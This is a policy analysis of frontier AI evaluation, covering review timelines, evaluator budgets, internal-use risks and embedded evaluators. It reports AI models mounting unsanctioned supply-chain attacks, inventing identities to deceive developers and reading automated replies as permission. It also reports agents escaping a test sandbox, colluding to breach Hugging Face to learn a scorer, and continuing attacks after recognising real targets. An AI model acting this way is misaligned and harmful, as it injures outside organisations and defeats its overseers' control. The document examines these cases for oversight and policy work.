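GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model invented identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and slipped malicious code into shared software. It often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably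 automated.

UK AISI published these figures on 28 September, but OpenAI had known about the behaviour for at least 25 days. Its system card of 3 September, the day the release began, includes earlier findings from the institute. Astra had acted this way in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12 per cent rate is less than half the one published later. The reason for the difference is unclear, although the institute was still running follow-up experiments when the card came out.

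No public evidence shows that the finding changed the release, though OpenAI may have made changes privately. OpenAI did add monitoring for misbehaviour whenever customers' models use tools, but it said this system grew out of its experience of using Astra internally. On the day UK AISI published, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Vanguard's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). A similar fault, which OpenAI had found itself, helped to stop that release.

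OpenAI could have defended the September release with its own results, which ranked the two models in the opposite order. In one test, it set very hard hacking problems and planted a tempting target outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that Astra was better behaved, but acknowledged that a test with two planted targets provides little evidence about other situations.

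A low rate can also reflect a lack of skill. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes simulations run after Mythos 5 attacked real targets during a UK AISI test in July. Some models in the simulations said they stopped because of practical obstacles, while others said the attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's perfect record in the Astra study may therefore be partly due to weaker hacking skills.

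UK AISI's result was a stronger reason to attach conditions to Astra's release than to forbid it. Clearer instructions cut the behaviour from 12 per cent of runs to 0.4 per cent, and the institute suggested that isolating and monitoring the model might also be needed. An authority could have required all three measures before the launch. To justify a ban, it would have needed to show that customers would still face serious danger with those measures in place, which nobody had tested.

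### Acting on uncertain evidence

Sceptics conclude that evidence of this kind can't justify a ban. They argue that withholding a useful model is certain to deprive people of its benefits, while predicting harm from its release requires a series of guesses. They also worry that officials could always find a simulation in which a model misbehaves. Most of the models in the investigation of Mythos 5 sometimes took unsanctioned actions, so a rule against releasing any model that did so would keep almost every frontier model off the market.

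Supporters of regulation reply that officials in every field have to act before they are certain, and that the law can settle what they do by assigning the burden of proof. Suppose a law barred the release of any model that could complete The Last Ones more than half the time. In April, Mythos Preview's interval, based on ten runs, was 11 to 60 per cent, so neither the government nor the developer could have proved which side of 50 per cent the true rate was on. The model could have gone on sale if the burden of proof was on the government, and would have stayed off the market if it was on the developer.

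Developers already act on unresolved evidence. In August, for example, OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra before it had finished assessing the model.

But if developers bear the burden of proof, they need a realistic way to meet it, or the rule becomes a ban. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model misbehaves in fewer than one run in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 runs without a single failure. A large company can simulate that many runs. But if the model can tell that they are simulated, even a million runs without a failure would prove little about how it behaves outside the tests.

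### Better tests

The most useful next cyber test would be a simulation in which the model has to break into a network from outside while a human security team defends it. UK AISI already plans to test models from starting points both inside and outside the Zero Energy network. If models regularly took over a defended network, it would be hard to argue that their test scores were irrelevant to real companies. If the defenders caught nearly every attack in time, the sceptics' case would be much stronger.

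Evaluators should also test the version the developer intends to sell, with its safeguards on, and give the attackers as much time and money as a serious criminal group would have. Comparing the results with those from the unprotected model would show how much danger the safeguards remove.

In biology, researchers could repeat the novice trial with current models and more people. Detecting an improvement from 20 to 30 per cent would take roughly 600 participants. Researchers would also need to include trained biologists, since a model might help experts much more than beginners.

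Evaluators could build a record of how accurate their warnings are. UK AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it at the first attempt. Evaluators could make similar predictions about harm before each release, such as how many serious attacks would involve the model within a year, and check them against later investigations. If the models they rated as dangerous were involved in far more attacks than the others, officials would have a much better reason to withhold the next model rated that way.

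## Whether evaluators can work as fast as models are released

Even a good test can't stop a release if the results arrive after the launch. UK AISI published its full study of GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. Evaluators can fall behind because reviews take too long or too many models arrive at once.

### How quickly the leading model changes

Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until the end of June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

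A 30-day review takes up about 61 per cent of seven weeks, and a 60-day review takes longer than the whole period.

These figures probably overstate what a company would lose by waiting while its rivals did not. Epoch counted every change of leading model, even when a developer replaced its own model and kept the lead. The Decoder notes that the improvements from one leading model to the next have also become smaller. A slightly better model may not bring any new danger.

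### Nine reviews at once

American developers released about nine models in September 2026. The models included Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Google offered first to a small group of partners.

A formula from queueing theory, Little's law, gives the number of reviews under way at any time:

L = λW

Here λ is the number of models that arrive each day and W is the number of days each review takes. Nine models in 30 days is 0.3 a day, so with 30-day reviews an institute would have nine under way on average and complete about 110 a year. September may have been unusually busy, but an institute has to be able to handle busy months.

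Reviewing fewer models, or some more briefly, would cut the caseload by more than half. The table assumes that three of September's nine models pass a capability threshold and that six of the nine are small updates. These numbers and the lengths of the short checks are illustrative.

| Rule | Work in the month | Average reviews under way |
|---|---|---|
| Review every model | Nine reviews of 30 days | 9 |
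| Review only models above a threshold | Nine checks of three days, then three reviews of 30 days | 3.9 |
| Let small updates rely on their predecessors' tests | Three reviews of 30 days, six of five days | 4 |
| Combine both rules | Nine checks of three days, two reviews of 30 days, one of five days | 3.1 |

A threshold works only if the short check is reliable, because a dangerous model that slips past it gets no further review.

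Relying on tests of a model's predecessor is riskier. UK AISI had tested Mythos Preview before a newer checkpoint became the first model to complete the Cooling Tower simulation. GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved more than the version already on sale. Evaluators would therefore need to repeat the most important tests on every update, however small the developer says the changes are.

An institute also needs spare capacity, because launches bunch together. Anthropic and OpenAI released three of that month's models on September 22, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Suppose one team can review ten models a month, working on one at a time. In the simplest queueing model, where arrivals are random and reviews vary widely in length, the average time from submission to result is 1/(10 − λ) months, where λ is now the number of models arriving per month. If five models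 arrive each month, developers wait an average of six days for a result. If nine arrive, they wait an average of 30 days, although the team spends an average of only three days on each model.

### How long testers have had

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate some of its newest models. GPT-4's testers had six months, and one of them told the newspaper that they found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its evaluations more efficient.

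In 2026, some outside testers still had only days to test a model, as Apollo Research did with Astra. UK AISI had not finished its follow-up experiments on Astra when the release began.

Government reviews have sometimes lasted longer. The administration held back the public launch of GPT-5.6 for about two weeks, but it isn't clear how much of that time officials spent on tests. The administration was still building its testing framework when it asked OpenAI to limit the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

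Developers often report how much work outside testers did, which is a poor guide to how long the testers had. For example, Anthropic reported thousands of hours of attacks on Fable 5's safeguards. Fifty people could put in 4,000 hours in two weeks, but they would miss a weakness that appears only after a month of use.

Tests can take hours, weeks or longer. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in about five hours. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models work for weeks at a time on MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, to rebuild existing programs from scratch. If one run takes two weeks and the developer then changes the model, a 30-day review leaves time for only one more run. A laboratory trial with hundreds of novices would take far longer than any review period now under discussion.

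Tests will probably get longer as models improve. An evaluator testing whether a model can sustain a month-long attack may have to let it work for much of a month, although a fast model could finish sooner.

### Staff and money

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press puts that at about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds half of a two-year government loan, which brings CAISI's total to about $15 million, and reports that UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. Both comparisons imply that UK AISI's budget is roughly $80 million to $90 million.

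If CAISI spent its whole $10 million on 110 reviews a year, it would have about $91,000 for each. That would have to cover specialists, computing power and secure facilities, with nothing left for research or for tests of foreign models. If it reviewed only three models a month, it would have about $278,000 for each.

CAISI's past output also falls well short of September's caseload. Its first agreements with developers date from late August 2024, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). NIST counted 40-odd evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since those agreements. Some of the evaluations took place after release, and a short one may have been much less work than a 30-day review.

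Pay also affects hiring. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that qualified testers could easily earn more in the private sector. Still, Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The White House removed Collin Burns in April 2026, four days after he started. He had moved across the country and given up shares in Anthropic, his former employer, to take the job, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The centre still had no permanent leader on 8 November.

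No statute establishes CAISI, so an administration can reorganise it or reassign its work without asking Congress. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee advanced a bill in late June to make the centre permanent. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, which Transformer explains was the limit under a House budget rule. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount. The bill will lapse in January if Congress doesn't pass it.

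The executive order gives much of the new cyber testing to other agencies, which could add capacity. The NSA has expertise and classified information that CAISI lacks. But CISA, which shares responsibility for the benchmark, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials under Trump, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

### The limits on CAISI's reports

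In early June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the executive order. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, first reported the instruction on 9 June and named the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials. Hindustan Times reprinted the report as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models and share its results inside the government.

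Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. But secrecy can also slow testing. If CAISI finds a better way to measure a dangerous ability and can't publish it, university researchers and private evaluators may spend months working it out themselves.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, raised a similar concern on 26 June. His letter supported the NSA's role but asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers, and pointed to CAISI's public reports on security flaws in Chinese models.

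Some of the centre's work has become public despite the restrictions. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had developed with CAISI. But by November the centre had still not resumed publishing its own research, according to the Associated Press.

### American tests before British ones

In September the Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before foreign partners received the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

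Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving UK AISI access, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. But UK AISI did test another American model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release in September.

On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit, described this as a reversal of American policy. Narayan was confident that access would continue, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He did not list every model under test, according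 to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute's December results for a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra show that it again had early access to at least one leading OpenAI model.

Testing in sequence would make the time problem worse. If American testers took 30 days and British testers then took another 30, a developer would wait 60 days instead of the 30 needed for simultaneous tests. If the developer kept to its original launch date, the British testers would have only the days remaining after the Americans finished.

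That loss could be serious, because UK AISI finds flaws that other testers miss. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 each credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with finding none. CAISI may have reported some privately.

### The case that testing can keep up

Once a test exists, evaluators can automate much of it and run many copies at once. DualChem has 600 questions, and Scale has already used it on about 30 models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Even demanding tests can fit into a short review if evaluators have enough computing power. If they need 3,000 five-hour runs to show that a failure is rare, they could finish in just over six days with 100 copies of the model running day and night.

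Evaluators can also start before a model is finished. CAISI has tested unreleased models, and UK AISI has compared successive checkpoints of Mythos Preview. If an institute gets access during training, it can set up its tests early and use the last weeks to look for changes. Evaluators embedded in a company could start even earlier.

Evaluators could avoid duplicating work by sharing results. CAISI and UK AISI have an agreement to share research and testing, so one could concentrate on biology while the other examined cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using government-funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as outside assessors. These centres already have technical staff, secure buildings and defence contracts. According to the proposal, however, another assessor would add time,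 so the centres would speed up reviews only if they took over work that agencies now do themselves.

### The case that it can't

Writing a test can take much longer than running it. DualChem, the first benchmark from a partnership that Scale and CAISI announced in February 2025, was released about 20 months after the announcement. If each model led Epoch's index for seven weeks, the top position would change about 12 times in 20 months. The partners may not have worked on DualChem for all of that time, but evaluators can't design a new test of this kind during a 30-day review.

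Tests also become less useful over time because models can learn the answers to widely distributed questions. Scale kept DualChem's questions out of public circulation for this reason. Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI and now runs an AI company, calls for public, standardised testing tools in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) because the capacity to check AI systems is growing more slowly than the systems' abilities. Public tools would let more people run tests, but they would also let developers train models to pass those tests. Publishing the software and scoring methods while keeping the questions secret would reduce this problem, though someone would still have to write new questions.

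People also have to interpret the results. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that an agent can book the right flight and still make a huge mistake along the way. A program that checks only the booking would miss the mistake. A person who spent ten seconds on each step would need about 14 working weeks to read a thousand runs of 200 steps each. Another AI model could review them much faster, but evaluators would have to check that it flagged what mattered.

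More computing power does not speed up every part of a review. Engineers need time to repair a flaw, and testers then have to attack the new version. Studies of human novices take months. David Sacks, one of the president's technology advisers, has warned that an overzealous testing process, whoever runs it, could slow deployment and hinder innovation.

Well-funded evaluators could probably keep up with a few of the most capable models when testing for dangers they already know how to measure. CAISI's current budget seems far too small for a thorough review of every release, and no budget would let evaluators finish a long study of human users in 30 days.

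### Figures that would settle it

After each model's launch, developers and evaluators could publish three dates without revealing anything dangerous: when testers got access, when they reported, and when the release began. Outsiders could then see whether testers usually had three days or 30, and how often they were still working when the public got the model.

Evaluators could also test some models for 90 days, continuing after release if necessary, and record when they found each serious flaw. If they found 95 per cent of the flaws in the first 30 days, a longer review would add little, but if they found only 60 per cent, a 30-day review would miss the other 40 per cent.

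Evaluators could check whether it is safe to rely on earlier tests for small updates by fully reviewing a random sample of those updates. If they found no new danger in 30 updates, as many as about 10 per cent of all such updates could still be dangerous, so they would need a much larger sample before relying on earlier tests.

CAISI could publish how much staff time and computing power a typical review takes without disclosing what the review found. If a review occupies ten people full time for a month, reviewing every model at September's pace would take 90 testers, and reviewing only three models a month would take 30. With those figures, Congress could judge whether the right budget is closer to $20 million or $100 million.

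## Whether public release is the right point to control

A check at release can stop only dangers that begin with release. Critics object that companies run their most capable models internally long before they sell them, and that other developers soon give away models with similar abilities.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the first objection, which is that outside testers have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before launch. By then an unreleased model could already have started running without authorisation inside the company, or corrupted the training of its successor. Much also depends on the company's monitoring and on how staff respond to warnings, which nobody can judge by testing the model alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both had accidents of this sort in 2026, which harmed outside organisations.

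### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment it believed was cut off from the internet. On 8 July the models, running as agents, got online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

The agents were trying to pass the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and took part anyway.

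The agents gained administrator-level control over part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, took passwords and other credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. They also misused a customer's account at another service. OpenAI's own customers lost no data. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

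Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw warning signs for weeks and failed to act on several of them. By 26 May, agents in training had found a way onto the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed forbidden internet access. A security alert on 27 June led staff to one of the cyber tests, but they advised that the test could continue. A week later, agents overloaded a service they had taken over inside the research environment. OpenAI fixed what it had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July.

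An outside reviewer who saw the May evidence would have had about six weeks to demand better containment before the attack began. But the reviewer would have needed to interpret that evidence better than OpenAI did. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still had not realized that the agents were communicating on a large scale.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of the runs, models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incident happened in April.

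Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious harm when it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model compromised an application at another organisation.

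Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real, while the research model, the newest of the three, stopped. Anthropic was cautiously encouraged but noted that three accidents are not a controlled comparison. The two victims Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions.

### What a release rule would have covered

OpenAI's agents ran on two models. The one that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a few of its staff used. A rule requiring approval before release would therefore not have applied to it. The voluntary American review would not have covered it either, because that review takes place when a developer is about to share a model with trusted partners. The EU AI Office can order a company to take a model off the market, but the prototype was never on the market.

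The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol. After the delay the government had requested, OpenAI released it to the public two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. But the agents in the test ran without the public version's filters. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have detected the attack as unsafe, and Anthropic says its own would have blocked what its models did. If they are right, these models were more dangerous inside the companies than outside, and a reviewer could have been correct to clear GPT-5.6 for public release.

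A release rule might even make such accidents more likely, because requiring more testing would mean more runs with safeguards switched off. Any authority that required the tests would need to set standards for containing them.

Courts can deal with harm whether or not a company has released the model. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit might make OpenAI more careful, but it could not have stopped the attack.

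### How far behind open-weight models are

The second objection is that restricting one company's model achieves little if people can soon download an equivalent. American rules do not bind developers in China, who make many of the best open-weight models, and the White House framework reportedly exempts American open-weight models too.

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January on its general capabilities index. Two other comparisons cover cyber skills. A July study by Britain's AISI, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, tested two Chinese models, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a more recent finding.

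| What was compared | Open-weight model | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General capabilities (Epoch AI, May) | Best available since January | 4 on average |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI, July) | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI, July) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| Simulated attacks on networks (AISI, July) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Cyber capabilities (Epoch AI, October) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

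The gap in UK AISI's tests had been six to ten months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. Epoch used a different measure, so its October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again. A single number also can't describe the gap for every skill. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on a long simulated attack than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier.

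The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. UK AISI estimated that a long run on the simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models. The open-weight models' safeguards hardly hindered the tests.

Uren (2026), who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, concluded prematurely in June that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over access to Mythos moot. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. UK AISI warned that the lag it measured in open-weight models does not predict how soon they will match the large jump that Mythos Preview made in April.

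### What defenders can do with the time

If anyone can download a model with the same capability four months after a company could first have released its own, a limited release gives defenders at most about 120 days. They need that time to find the flaws that the model can exploit, write fixes and get users to install them.

A government review can use up some of the time before open-weight developers match a frontier model. Suppose that lag is four months, and officials examine the model for 30 days before any defender gets access. That leaves about 90 days. If defenders take 30 days to find the most important flaws and software makers take another 30 to fix them, users have about 30 days to install the updates. With a seven-month lag, they would have about 120. Giving defenders access during the review would add up to 30 days in either case.

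Software makers also have to deliver a fix quickly once they publish its code, because an attacker can learn about the flaw from it. Epoch reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per release. An organisation that takes months to install updates, as a hospital with old equipment might, would need to isolate its vulnerable machines instead.

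Who gets early access also matters. ORF Middle East objects that those who approve a few hundred organisations cannot anticipate who will be attacked next. This is a good reason to include companies with widely used software, since their fixes also protect organisations without early access. But a victim may need a capable model of its own during an attack. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

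Limited releases could keep defenders ahead, because by the time an open-weight model catches up with a closed one, defenders may have early access to a better closed model. This works much less well in biology, because a software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can protect a population against a new pathogen that fast.

### Why release still matters

Release determines how many people can misuse a model. If one person in 100,000 would use it for a serious crime, a company with 2,000 employees would probably have no such employee, while a service with 100 million users would have about 1,000 such users.

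The comparison is less reassuring when agents cause harm without anyone asking them to. Only a few OpenAI employees used the research prototype, but METR reports that the company launched tens of thousands of agents, across several models, in the tests that led to the attack. The danger from such agents depends more on how many there are and what they can access than on how many people use the model.

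Release is also easy to see, unlike what a company's agents do on its own servers. Outsiders learned of the July attack because Hugging Face reported it, and they might never have learned of Anthropic's incidents if the company had not searched its records.

For an open-weight model, which nobody can recall, release is also the last chance to keep control.

An authority with power over release could also make a developer account for its internal conduct, for example by refusing to clear a new product until the company disclosed its recent accidents and repaired its test environment. Such an authority would have had leverage over how OpenAI handled its research prototype, which the company never intended to sell, because OpenAI wanted to sell GPT-5.6.

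### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside review of internal models began before the accidents. Early in 2026, METR ran a pilot study of the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

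Anthropic promised in September to embed outside evaluators and give them access similar to that of employees, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

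On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will check whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, including during internal use (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
- METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
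- Transluce will spend six weeks on site examining how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not give them the employee-level access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, made the same complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects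 to deepen the relationships over time.

The internal messages could matter a great deal to an evaluator. Before the July attack, some OpenAI staff had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet, while the leaders handling security incidents did not understand what was happening. An evaluator who could read both groups' messages would have had a chance to connect them, but might not have had that chance with only selected test results.

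The companies also have some say over what evaluators publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that in early October both companies were seeking strict editorial control, according to people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it only removes confidential information. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

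Evaluators who depend on invitations may also hold back. METR acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from admitting investigators after future accidents affected some of its decisions while drafting and editing its Hugging Face report, though it stood by its conclusions.

None of the announced agreements appears to let an evaluator stop a training run or restrict a model's internal use. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on development decisions.

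### Safety cases before training

OpenAI has also proposed that developers prepare a safety case before a large training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. A reviewer could challenge each claim in it.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer should be able to support before continuing frontier development: that training did not reward the model for undermining its developers, that rigorous tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never tried to undermine them during internal use, and that monitors would notice the reasoning behind an attempt.

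Most of these claims are about a model that already exists. Before training starts, a developer can show how it will contain and monitor the new model, but it can only predict how the model will behave. A useful safety case would therefore need updating during training, with an agreed point at which the developer must stop if the evidence contradicts the case. For example, a safety case for OpenAI's summer tests would have included the claim that the agents could not reach the internet, which the events of 26 May had already disproved.

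OpenAI said its November assessments complemented "our safety cases", which suggests it has begun to use safety cases. No outside body is known to have approved one before a training run began.

### Legal duties on internal use

California partly regulates internal use. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from using its models internally, and the developer must regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks. But the state can't use these summaries to halt the work.

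The FRONTIER Act would go further, since its suspension orders could cover internal use. The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have helped in July, because it excludes incidents during structured testing. Neither bill had passed by early December 2026, and no American or European law in force requires a developer to get permission before using a new model internally.

A permission rule would also have to define when internal use begins. The agents that reached the internet in May were still in training, so a rule that covered only employees' use of the finished model would have applied too late. To cover such cases, the rule would have to apply from when a company first lets a model in training run software or connect to a network.

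## What an evaluation regime needs for its results to bind

A developer that wants to launch regardless of testing can decline the test, give evaluators a tamer version of the model, dispute what the result means, wait for a deadline to pass, or launch anyway and pay the fine. A regime has to prevent all of this, and it has to stop officials from using their power against one company while sparing another. To do so, it needs to meet the nine conditions below. American regulators of drugs, mergers and aircraft have long experience with most of them, although software differs in important ways from what they regulate.

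### A review the developer can't avoid

First, the law has to specify when a review starts. A company can stay out of CAISI's programme by not signing an agreement. Merger law shows how hard a deal can be to undo when the government finds out late. El Paso Natural Gas bought a potential competitor in 1957, and the government needed 17 years of litigation to undo the purchase. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 therefore made companies report deals above a certain size and wait before completing them.

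An AI law could use computing power, revenue or a short capability test to trigger a review. It also needs a trigger for updates. The American AI Security Act would require a review before a model's first release and again after "substantial modifications", MeriTalk reports. If the developer decides which modifications are substantial, it decides when another review is required. A safer rule would require at least a short check whenever the developer changes the model's parameters or loosens its safeguards.

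Merging companies can't easily hide the size of their deal, but only the developer knows how much computing power it used. The law would need audits and whistleblower protection to make computing power a reliable trigger. Late action is also a worse problem for AI than for mergers, because a court can eventually split a merged company but can't retrieve an open-weight model after its release.

Second, evaluators need both the model without its safeguards and the version customers will get, or they can't tell how much the safety of the release depends on those safeguards.

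Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator assesses something other than the final product. The aircraft had a system, MCAS, that could push its nose down automatically. Boeing designed it for high speeds, then extended it to low speeds. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group that decides what training airline pilots need. The group's report omitted MCAS. In 2018 and 2019, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down before two crashes that killed 346 people.

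A developer can change a model's filters within hours of a test, so evaluators would have to keep checking the public service after launch. They could also record a digital fingerprint of the model's parameter file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

### A standard and someone to apply it

Third, officials need to set the threshold before they see the result. Otherwise the developer can't plan for it, and officials can adjust it to suit the company in front of them. Under FAA guidance, for example, a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate this from the failure rates of parts, but nobody can do the same for a language model, partly because attackers look for its failures.

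A threshold for AI models would have to be based on test results. For example, a model might fail if testers could use the commercial version to complete a standard network attack in more than half of their attempts. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* (2026) acknowledges that some technical details may need to stay classified but calls on the government to publish the criteria. Developers could then plan for the standard without seeing the test questions.

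Fourth, a named official needs the power to stop a release or attach conditions to it. A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it based on evidence the company must supply. The FDA can also approve a drug with restrictions, such as allowing only certified pharmacies to dispense it. An AI official could similarly approve a limited release, or require a repair before a wider one.

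The FDA mostly weighs benefits and risks for the same patients, but an AI official would have to weigh the convenience of millions of users against harm to a hospital that had never used the model. Drug review is also far too slow to copy. A standard review of a new drug takes about a year from submission, and at the pace since early 2024, the leading AI model would change about seven times in that time.

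### What happens when time runs out

The fifth condition concerns the default on timeout, which is what happens to the release if evaluators miss their deadline. American law uses three defaults:

- A company may start testing a drug on people 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency orders a clinical hold.
- A new drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, even if the agency misses its target date.
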